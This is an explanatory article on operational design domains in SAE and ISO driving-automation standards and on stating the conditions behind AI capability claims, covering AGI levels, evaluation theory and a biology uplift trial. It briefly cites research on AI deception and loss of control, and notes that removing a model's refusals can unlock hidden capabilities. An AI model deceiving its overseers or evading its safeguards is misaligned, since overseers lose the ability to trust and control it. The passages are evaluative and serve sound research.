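# Operational design domains for claims about general-purpose AI capabilities

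## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer has designed a driving automation feature. These can be almost any kind of condition, such as the type of road, the weather, the speed of traffic, the hour of the day or the presence of pedestrians. If a carmaker builds a feature to steer and brake by itself on motorways in dry weather, a snowy village street is outside its ODD. The term comes from road vehicles, but engineers have since applied it to other AI systems. It is relevant to claims about general-purpose AI models because the scales that rank these models by capability have no field for such conditions.

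Most uses of the term go back to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in aerospace, cars and commercial vehicles, wrote the current edition, of April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it marked for revision in October 2025, so the wording may change soon.

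SAE International defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions that a system, or one of its features, is specifically designed for. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, a vehicle may be designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck may be designed only to carry parts from a sea port by a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in the daytime. The first edition of SAE's J3016, in 2014, used "driving mode" instead of ODD, but the committee later dropped that term because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

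The designers determine whether a road is in a car's ODD, and how well the car drives there doesn't change that.

### The six levels

People mostly know J3016 for its levels, which sort features by who does which part of the driving. The levels rely on two terms. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination or route. Fallback is the response when the system cannot continue, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving its ODD. A person or the system must then take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

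| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | Who performs the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained part of the driving | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The whole driving task | A person who is ready to take over on request | Limited |
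| 4 | High driving automation | The whole driving task | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The whole driving task | System | Unlimited |

The level belongs to a feature, and one car may have several features. SAE International describes a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature engaged, so its owner is sometimes a driver and sometimes a passenger. Each feature has exactly one ODD. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, corrects a common mistake on this point in *OpenODD*, its concept for a computer-readable language for writing ODDs. A highway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD that includes both, not two ODDs.

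"Limited", which appears four times in the last column of the table, could describe a feature that only parks the car or one that drives on every freeway in a country. SAE International acknowledges that what a system does and where it does it are independent questions, but its committee combined them into a single list of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs both the level and the ODD, a pair that J3016 calls a usage specification. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples of ODDs.

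The level number therefore doesn't show how large an ODD is, and it is a poor guide to how hard a system is to build. Level 4 vehicles such as people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed courses, where physical barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International uses the levels to name arrangements between person and machine, without implying that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. The limits in an ODD are also an uncertain measure of the technology, since a manufacturer may set them for reasons of revenue or risk management.

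Manufacturers assign the level themselves. SAE International holds that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would establish a feature's level, so the level expresses what the designers intended. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it has a test driver on board, ready to intervene. The ODD similarly describes the conditions the feature is designed for, and evidence that the feature performs well in those conditions has to come from elsewhere.

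J3016's level numbers reach the public more easily than the operating conditions do. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. Users see the levels in the media and consider them when buying a car, but the study found a gap between what the taxonomy offers and what its audiences understand and need. The researchers call for a revision but concede that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, has worked on explaining the conditions instead. It drew up a list of defined variables that developers of Level 4 fleets can use to explain an ODD to public agencies and the general public.

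### Two Level 4 features

Take two features modelled on examples in J3016. One is a driverless shuttle that follows a fixed route around a university campus, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h. The other is a feature in a private car that drives at high speed on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, where the lane markings are good. (The exact limits are for illustration.)

The two are identical by the table's criteria. Each does the whole driving task inside its ODD and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, and nobody on board has to supervise. The person in the driver's seat of the private car is allowed to fall asleep.

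The two systems have little in common in use. The freeway feature may cover thousands of miles of road, but it cannot take its owner all the way to work, because somebody has to drive to the on-ramp and from the off-ramp. The shuttle completes every trip it starts, but it may not have a steering wheel, and it is outside its ODD a hundred metres off its route. Its designers had to deal with pedestrians and cyclists, who cross in front of it all day but are barred by law from the freeway. The freeway feature's designers had to deal with merging at speed, which the shuttle never does.

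The freeway feature's ODD covers a greater length of road, while the shuttle's includes a wider variety of road users. Neither ODD contains the other, and a good safety record in one is weak evidence about the other. Someone who knew only that a company had "reached Level 4" could not tell which of the two it had built.

### How the conditions are written down

An ODD has to be more exact than "good weather" to be useful to a test engineer or a city council. In August 2020, the British standards body BSI published the first widely used scheme, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, known as PAS 1883. BSI meant it as a minimum list of conditions, arranged as a hierarchy, mainly for organisations that run trials and manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), adopted the taxonomy and added rules for writing a definition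 with it. BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025, and the current PAS 1883, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to implementing the ISO standard.

The scheme has three branches:

- **Scenery** covers whatever stays in one place: road types, junctions, lane markings, signs, the road surface and zones such as a school zone or a port. A bridge that opens for ships is scenery, since its state changes and its location does not.
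- **Environmental conditions** are weather, particles in the air, light and, less obviously, data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Each branch divides further. Under scenery, for instance, the "drivable area" splits into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface, and "edge" splits again, down to items such as grass shoulders and snowbanks. ISO gives all the attributes equal importance and lets users add more, provided they do not conflict with the existing ones.

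With the branches in place, the author of an ODD marks conditions as included or excluded, or makes one depend on another. An invented ODD for the campus shuttle might begin like this:

| Branch | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | The campus route | The stretch past the loading dock | |
| Environment | Daylight; rain below 2.5 mm/h | Snow | |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars | | Own speed up to 40 km/h when dry, 25 km/h in rain |

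The figure for rain is ISO's own example of light rain. An author who includes an attribute also includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy, so "rain" with no number attached covers cloudbursts too. A developer whose vehicle can manage only light rain therefore has to specify the limit one level down. Likewise, everything inside the campus boundary belongs to the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it, which is why the loading dock needs its own entry. Conditional entries handle combinations, as in ISO's example of a top speed of 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it. A limit can also refer to time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

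Now suppose that someone rides a horse across the campus. The table has no entry for horses, and ASAM, citing PAS 1883, says that the list of attributes can never be exhaustive. ASAM therefore leaves the list open but requires each ODD to classify every attribute on the current list as in or out, with a sharp boundary. A default rule covers whatever the ODD does not mention. A permissive definition includes anything not excluded, so the horse is within the shuttle's ODD, while a restrictive definition includes only what is named, so the horse is outside it. Two ODDs with identical entries can therefore differ considerably, and a reader has to know the default before relying on either.

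Different people may write an ODD for the same vehicle at different levels of detail. A city council might write a rough one when buying a shuttle service, and a manufacturer might write a much more detailed one for its safety case. ISO allows this as long as both define their boundaries objectively.

### When the conditions stop holding

An ODD describes a system, and ISO has separate terms for the world around the vehicle. The target operational domain is the place where the vehicle will have to work, including everything that can happen there. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle right now. If the campus gets snow and the shuttle's ODD excludes it, the target domain extends beyond the ODD, and the operator needs a plan for snowy days. In practice there is always some gap, because no definition covers everything that can occur in a real place.

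SAE International expects every Level 3 and Level 4 feature to monitor and enforce its own ODD, which includes refusing to engage outside it. Level 1 and Level 2 features also have limited ODDs, but the driver judges whether the conditions are suitable. A driver who turns on Level 1 cruise control in fog may be outside the feature's ODD without any warning from the car.

While driving, the system keeps comparing current conditions with the ODD. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. The comparison works only if the ODD is written in terms that the vehicle can sense, which ISO requires. ISO does not set requirements for the monitoring itself, so its quality depends on the manufacturer.

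A brief lapse need not count as an exit. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature relies on its map, its other sensors and the car in front until they reappear. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature prompts the person to take over. If every faded line counted as an exit, the feature would constantly hand back control. But tolerating brief lapses means that the edge of the ODD, though precise on paper, depends in operation on when the system determines that a lapse has lasted too long.

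ISO says the system should detect an approaching exit from its operational design domain early enough to respond, and allows three responses. The system may switch to a degraded mode with lower performance, hand control to a person, or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has gone wrong, the vehicle may stop in a parking bay, on the shoulder of the road or even in the lane where it was already travelling.

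At Level 3, the feature hands over driving to a person. For example, a feature that drives only in freeway traffic jams leaves its ODD when the jam clears. It then issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person, who did not have to watch the road before the request but had to stay alert enough to notice it, then either drives on or pulls over. If nobody responds, the car may have what J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE International counts this as a function of the vehicle and leaves it outside the levels.

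At Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback without human help. When the freeway is about to end, the private car from the earlier example alerts the person in the driver's seat, who will normally want to drive the rest of the way. If the person stays asleep, the car performs the fallback. It might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights, switch off propulsion and call for roadside assistance. It may go slightly outside its ODD while doing so, since it may have to stop just past the end of the freeway. As rain gets heavier, the campus shuttle would first slow to 25 km/h, which keeps it inside its ODD, and then stop at the roadside before the rain reached 2.5 mm/h.

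A Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD may not have to stop. It may ask a remote human for help, and the human may send it a new path around the roadworks. SAE International classes this as remote assistance, because the system still does all the driving.

J3016 treats driving inside the ODD, falling back and reaching a minimal risk condition as separate functions, and a system can be good at one and unable to do another. Level 3 and Level 4 differ only in the last two. A Level 3 feature may drive as well as a Level 4 feature on the same road, and may even park itself on the shoulder when there is one, but it remains Level 3 if it sometimes has to rely on a person. ISO similarly advises testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the right behaviour may be to refuse to engage.

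### What "unlimited" means at Level 5

A Level 5 feature has no ODD limits, which ISO takes to mean that operation is "possible everywhere". SAE International is more careful in J3016, which requires the feature to be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. Its designers may not restrict it by weather, time of day or geography.

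The qualifier allows a Level 5 car to stop driving in a white-out snowstorm, on flooded roads or on glare ice. The car would perform the fallback, for example by pulling over, and wait for conditions to improve. It would still count as Level 5, since a human driver could not have managed either. Level 5 therefore has a boundary set by what people can do, while the manufacturer sets the boundary at lower levels.

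SAE International concedes that the requirement might be impossible to meet literally, even with the qualifier, so the committee relaxes it further. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons, because the restriction is not technological. A feature designed as Level 5 also does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one particular road it cannot handle. J3016's own example of a Level 5 vehicle operates on "all mapped roads in the US that are navigable by a human driver", which seems to add the condition that the roads be mapped.

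This boundary is only as precise as the terms "typically skilled" and "reasonably", which SAE International does not define. Drivers in northern Sweden and Florida would disagree about which roads are drivable in January, and the words "region of the world" only partly resolve this. Some cases are still clear: a car can be Level 5 if it pulls over on glare ice, but not if it was designed to drive only in daylight, however well it does so.

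## What a capability claim has to state

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can perform a kind of task at a given level, for example that a model writes code as well as a professional programmer. Researchers have tried to organize such claims by ranking systems on scales of capability levels. One of the best-known scales follows the precedent of the driving levels but has no counterpart to the ODD.

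Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind set out the scale, called "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper argued that a standard set of driving levels had allowed people to discuss policy and progress on autonomous vehicles clearly, and that AI could benefit from a similar set.

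### The Levels of AGI

J3016 has a single list, while Morris and colleagues use a matrix. The rows rank performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns show generality, meaning the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system does one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

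| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing piecework online, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
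| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

Most of the examples date from 2023, so the last column is a poor guide to current models. The researchers describe the placements as approximate. Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the 2024 text and became "Exceptional" in a September 2025 revision.

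From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. In September 2023 the researchers judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their overall rating was Level 1. The researchers recommended that developers publish this mixture of levels alongside the model, because the single rating hides it.

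Unlike the levels in J3016, the rows of the matrix rank quality. A car with Level 5 driving automation would probably be Level 4 or 5 in the matrix, but it would count as narrow AI because it only drives.

### Questions the matrix leaves open

Morris and colleagues point out that a definition of AGI popularised by Shane Legg (a co-author of the paper) and Ben Goertzel leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scale answers the second question by comparing systems with skilled adults, but it does not list the cognitive tasks of which a Competent AGI has to do "most". They suggest that a test should include language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills and creativity, among other things, but they propose no benchmark because, they say, the work is too complex and needs people from many disciplines and organisations.

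*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. The taxonomy narrows the choice of tasks, but someone still has to pick the tasks that test each ability and decide how much each ability counts.

The second open question is what proportion of the tasks a system must master. Morris and colleagues hesitate to give a number. At different points they ask for performance on "most" tasks, a pass on the majority of a future benchmark, and what they expect to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. If a system reaches the 50th percentile on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, it is a Competent AGI under a majority rule but still an Emerging one under a 90% rule. Morris and colleagues also write that failing some tasks that people can typically do is enough to show that a system falls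 short of a level. Read strictly, that would rule out a system that passes 99 tasks, so they add that at some point the remaining failures become too unusual to matter in practice. That argument bears on whether generality can have limits at all.

Some tasks might be compulsory. If learning new skills is one of them, a system that can't do it would not count as general, even if it passed everything else. The researchers favour a benchmark that includes learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think, but they leave open whether any task is a strict requirement.

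They also ask whether the people who set the human standard should be allowed to use software, perhaps even AI software, during the task. Their example is a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids wouldn't help a buyer much, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Whether to allow tools may depend on the task. The same question applies to the machine, since a model with a search engine and ten attempts is a different system from the same model answering once from memory.

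### One system, two levels

A system's rating can be higher than the performance most users get from it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, at Level 3, Expert, because its pictures were better than most people can draw. It fell short of Level 4 because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers or produced illegible text. They add that in practice it may have been only Competent, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. As evidence, they cite user studies and a market in which skilled prompt writers sold their prompts.

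The system therefore had a higher level with an expert user than with an ordinary customer. A reader who sees only "Expert" in the matrix cannot tell which user the rating applies to.

The rating follows from a principle that "Levels of AGI" calls "potential, not deployment". A system qualifies if it has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody has put it to work. This is sensible, because a definition based on how many workers AI has replaced, for example, would depend on law, ethics and public opinion as well as on what the system can do. But the paper also recommends benchmarks with "ecological validity", which resemble the real tasks that people value, and uses DALL-E 2 to argue that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance. A test with expert prompts measures potential, while a test with ordinary users measures something closer to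 deployment. Either is legitimate, as long as whoever reports the result says which was used.

They do discuss conditions of use, in a separate scale of six levels of autonomy from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". There they acknowledge that the interface, task, scenario and end user all substantially affect risk, but the capability level includes none of these.

### The full form of a claim

An operating envelope is the stated conditions under which a claim about an AI system holds. It plays the part for a capability claim that the ODD plays for a driving feature. Suppose that an electricity supplier announces that its new assistant "answers billing questions as well as our staff". A complete version of the claim would have eight parts. (All the details are invented.)

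| Part | What the supplier has to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and harness | The model, its version and the software around it | Model M, version 2, with a search tool for the tariff pages |
| Task family | The set of tasks the claim is about | Written questions about household electricity bills |
| Task distribution | How much weight each task gets in the overall result | 50% meter readings, 30% tariffs, 20% refunds; four questions in five in English |
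| Languages and inputs | The forms in which tasks may arrive | Typed text in English, Polish, Urdu or Welsh; no photographs |
| Budget | The limit on money, computing, time or attempts | One attempt, 60 seconds |
| Success criterion | What counts as a success | A billing specialist would accept both the amount and the explanation |
| Reliability threshold | The success rate the system must reach | 75% |
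| Reference population | The people with whom the supplier compares the system | Call-centre staff with a year's experience and the same tariff pages |

The first five parts make up the envelope, and the last three are the supplier's claims about performance inside it. A reader needs both groups, just as a driving feature needs both a level and an ODD.

Several of these parts already appear in lists drawn up for tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines the design of numerous evaluations and identifies what they have in common. An evaluator should give the system's name and version, and say whether it is a fine-tuned variant of another model. The evaluator should also record the "operational context", which includes whether the test reached the model through a raw programming interface or a chat assistant, the settings, the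 tools and the limit on queries. The supplier's claim turns a collection of results into a verdict, so it also needs a weight for each result and a threshold.

It can be hard to name the system that a capability claim is about, because what a model can do may depend on its harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, memory, tools and retries. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that can add, and that can also multiply if the prompt explains in detail how to do it by repeated addition. They point out that it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an existing ability or created a new one. The claim "the model with this prompt can multiply" avoids that question because it is about the combination that somebody tested, and it can be true even if "the model can multiply"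 is false.

People often confuse the success criterion with the measure they use to check it, a mistake Carro and colleagues warn against. In the billing example, a programmer might count an answer as correct whenever it contains the right amount. An answer with the right amount and an invented explanation would then pass the automatic check but fail the criterion.

The reference population can shift a rating by a whole level. If only one adult in five has a skill, a system that does exactly as well as the median skilled adult beats half of that fifth and everyone else, which is 90% of all adults. The system is Competent compared with skilled adults and would be Expert compared with adults in general. The matrix is meant to compare systems with skilled adults, but Morris and colleagues justify DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its images are better than *most people* can draw, which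 is a much easier standard than a comparison with illustrators.

### Pass or fail by weights alone

Readers of a capability claim are most likely to overlook the task distribution. Suppose the billing assistant correctly answers 90% of English questions and 60% of questions in the other languages, and the supplier has set the threshold at 75%.

| Share of questions in English | Overall success rate | Against a 75% bar |
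|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84% | Passes |
| 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% | Just passes |
| 20% | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% | Fails |

The assistant, questions, criterion and bar are the same in every row. A supplier that serves mostly English speakers can truthfully say that the assistant clears the bar, but a supplier with the opposite mix of customers that buys the assistant on that basis will find that it doesn't.

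Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second assistant answers 80% of questions correctly in every language. The first assistant beats it by 84% to 80% when 80% of the questions are in English, but loses by 80% to 66% when only 20% are. They tie when two-thirds of the questions are in English. The claim "the best assistant for billing questions" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the mix of languages.

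The weights don't always matter. The first assistant scores between 60% and 90% on every possible mix of languages, so it always passes a bar of 55% and fails a bar of 95%. The supplier could also use a stricter rule, such as at least 75% in each language. The assistant fails that rule under any mix, and a customer who writes in Urdu would probably rather know this than the average.

### What a score is evidence of

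The calculation treats an assistant's capability as its average score over some mix of questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is an assumption. A score is evidence of capability only when the evaluator has a theory of what capability consists of, and most evaluators never state theirs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly complains that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. He writes that people who want a model to do their taxes or price their insurance care whether it can do mathematics, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

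Jo and Wilson set out five theories, all of which psychologists and educational testers devised for humans:

- In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, φ = θ + ε. Evaluators who average results over a benchmark are using this theory, usually without naming it.
- Item response theory treats ability as a hidden quantity. The chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability, on how difficult the question is and on how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates.
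- Cognitive diagnostic models divide ability into separate skills, each of which a candidate either has or lacks.
- Bayesian network models add that some skills depend on others.
- Response time models also use how long the candidate takes.

The choice of theory affects the results. Two models that each answer eight questions out of ten have the same capability under classical test theory. Under item response theory, the one that missed the two most discriminating questions gets a lower estimate. Results can also differ between versions of the third theory, which allows for slips and lucky guesses. Jo and Wilson use the question 3 + 4 − 1, which needs both addition and subtraction. Suppose there is a 5% chance of slipping with the required skill and a 20% chance of guessing right without it. A candidate who can add but not subtract is expected to be right 20% of the time under a version that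 requires both skills, and 95% of the time under a version in which either skill is enough. An evaluator who picks the wrong version will misread the candidate's results.

All five theories assume that errors are noise, which averages out. This is fairly reasonable for people, but Jo and Wilson think it is false for current AI systems. Changes to a question's phrasing, the settings or the surrounding conversation can shift a model's performance systematically. They rewrite the classical equation as φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ, where the added terms stand for the shifts due to phrasing, settings and context. The equation gives a reason to state an envelope. If an evaluator tests with one phrasing, one group of settings and one system prompt, the score includes all three shifts, and readers can identify them only if the evaluator states those conditions. Benchmarks usually contain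 just one phrasing of each question, so the shift due to phrasing is hard to separate from the ability.

Theories about people can transfer badly to AI models. For example, a longer response time may mean that a person is thinking harder, but for a model it may mean that the server is busy. Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the computation the model uses instead, which makes the compute budget part of the measurement.

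They don't claim that any of the theories is the right one. A company that wants one number for a leaderboard can defend the average, but anyone who needs to know whether a model has a particular skill would do better with a theory that includes skills. Hidden abilities also pose problems. Kearns reports that when researchers extract underlying factors from the scores of many language models, the main factor tends to be a proxy for model size.

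Anwar and colleagues include the conditions in their definition of a capability. They write f|A ≈ g, which reads "model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*". Here *g* is the function that does the task perfectly, such as addition, and *A* is a subset of the relevant inputs, such as whole numbers. Under this definition, a model that adds whole numbers correctly but makes mistakes with decimals has the capability over whole numbers and lacks it over decimals, and no further verdict on whether it can "really" add is needed.

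The domain in which a capability holds may have exceptions that no human tester would think to list. In one reported finding, GPT-4 was considerably less accurate at counting things when the right answer was an unusual number like 83 than when it was a common one like 100.

The formula covers about half of the full form. The system and harness are *f*, the success criterion comes from *g*, and the task family and inputs are in *A*. To interpret ≈, somebody must still decide how close is close enough (the reliability threshold) and whether a rare input counts as much as a common one (the task distribution). The formula doesn't include a comparison with people.

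An evaluator can test only some of the inputs in *A*. Extending the result to the others requires a further argument, for instance that the model behaves smoothly between neighbouring inputs. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim and ask what evidence would support it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, apply this framework by asking whether an evaluation measures the intended capability, whether it covers the capability's full scope, and whether its findings hold outside the experiment. They put these questions to 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems, such as deception, and found that none did well on the third. A test of the billing assistant that uses invented questions might do well on the first two and still fail the third, because real customers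 leave out their account numbers and ask about two bills at once.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and do not suggest that a model has intentions like a person's. Their condition separates two kinds of failure that look identical in a table of scores. A model may fail to write a computer virus because it doesn't know how or because its developer trained it to refuse, and it lacks the capability only in the first case. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, which cannot distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that misunderstood the request or whose safety training suppressed the answer.

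### Can, reliably does, cannot

People use "capable" for at least three different claims, and an envelope affects each of them differently. Anwar and colleagues separate capabilities that are completely absent from a model, partially present or robustly present. Put in terms of conditions, the three are:

- *Can in some conditions.* There is at least one set of conditions in which the system succeeds.
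- *Does reliably across these conditions.* The system reaches the reliability threshold in every condition within the envelope.
- *Cannot in any conditions.* No prompt, tool, budget or user would make the system succeed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) defines two of these claims numerically, using the probability that the model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. The model can't solve tasks where this probability is practically zero, and it can reliably solve tasks where the probability is above a chosen threshold. It sometimes solves the tasks in between, perhaps by luck. A demonstration video is usually enough to show that the model can solve a task at least sometimes, but not whether it can do so reliably.

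Now suppose that a developer narrows the envelope. The developer of the billing assistant drops Urdu and Welsh, and the claim "reliably answers questions in all supported languages" becomes easier to satisfy and cheaper to check, since there are fewer conditions to test. It is still useful to an English or Polish customer, who can see that it applies to them. If the claim was true of four languages, it is also true of any two of them. (This holds for a threshold that applies to every condition. An average can go down when the envelope shrinks, as it would if the supplier dropped English.)

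A claim that a system cannot do something gives less assurance when it covers a narrower range of conditions. "The assistant cannot reveal another customer's address" is a valuable assurance if it covers every way of asking. "The assistant cannot reveal another customer's address when asked politely in English" is easier to prove but nearly worthless, because people trying to get the address will ask in some other way. The conditions that matter therefore depend on what those people might try.

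Showing that a model can't do something takes many tests, even under one condition. If a model fails 300 times in a row, this shows with 95% confidence that its chance of success is below about 1%. But if the chance is 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim therefore has to state a number of attempts as well as a low probability, and a determined attacker may make many attempts. Further tests don't help with conditions that nobody thought of. Anwar and colleagues observe that prompting and fine-tuning often uncover new capabilities, but that failing to uncover a capability this way can't rigorously establish that it is absent.

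Some researchers suggest that it might help to think of a capability as a computation inside the model, which the model has whether or not any prompt triggers it. If researchers could inspect all of a model's computations and found none that does addition, they would have a much better reason to say that the model cannot add. Current techniques for looking inside models are not good enough for this, so developers mostly have to argue from behaviour.

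On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI was declining to claim that Astra could not carry out attacks at that level, which is weaker than claiming that it could. That was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

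OpenAI could presumably have supported a narrower denial in August. It might have tested a version with refusals switched on, through the ordinary chat interface and under a time limit, and reported that the model did not complete an attack. That report could be accurate, and it would help someone deciding whether to offer that version to the public. But a security agency would learn very little from it about what could happen if someone stole the model and removed the refusals.

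*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is a rare example in biology of a careful test with a negative result. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either large language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

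The trial doesn't show that AI cannot help novices make viruses, because of both its statistics and its envelope. About four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% in the other group, though that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes somewhat lower success, no effect and more than double the success.

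The conditions are just as important. Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and their title includes the date. Their participants were novices, who may not have known what to ask, much as ordinary DALL-E 2 users didn't. Under those conditions, the trial is good evidence that access to the models did not enable a typical novice to finish the work in eight weeks, even though models of the time scored well on written biology tests. It doesn't show whether a trained biologist could finish with the same models, or a novice with a 2026 model.

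## Which tasks the claim covers

A company that wants to say its model can do office work has to decide what counts as office work. Nobody can test a model on everything office workers do, so researchers choose a few hundred tasks and treat the results as evidence about the rest. Their conclusion depends heavily on which tasks they choose.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a model on accountancy. She starts with a list of what accountants do, perhaps from a government survey of occupations. She removes tasks that a model can't attempt, such as counting stock in a warehouse, and tasks that she can't mark, such as advice that turns out well or badly ten years later. She asks accountants for real examples and discards any that are confidential or hard to follow without knowing the client. Each step is reasonable, but the remaining tasks are all digital, quick to mark and clearly described.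 If models are better at these tasks than at the rest of the job, their scores will be too high for accountancy as a whole.

### Two measurements of paid work

In October 2025 two teams published tests of whether AI can do work that people get paid for. Their results are hard to reconcile.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Among the occupations in each sector whose work mostly happens on a computer, it picked those that earn the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that the professional made, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

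The model received the request with the full context and produced its version without asking any questions. Other experts from the same occupation then compared it with the professional's version, with both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

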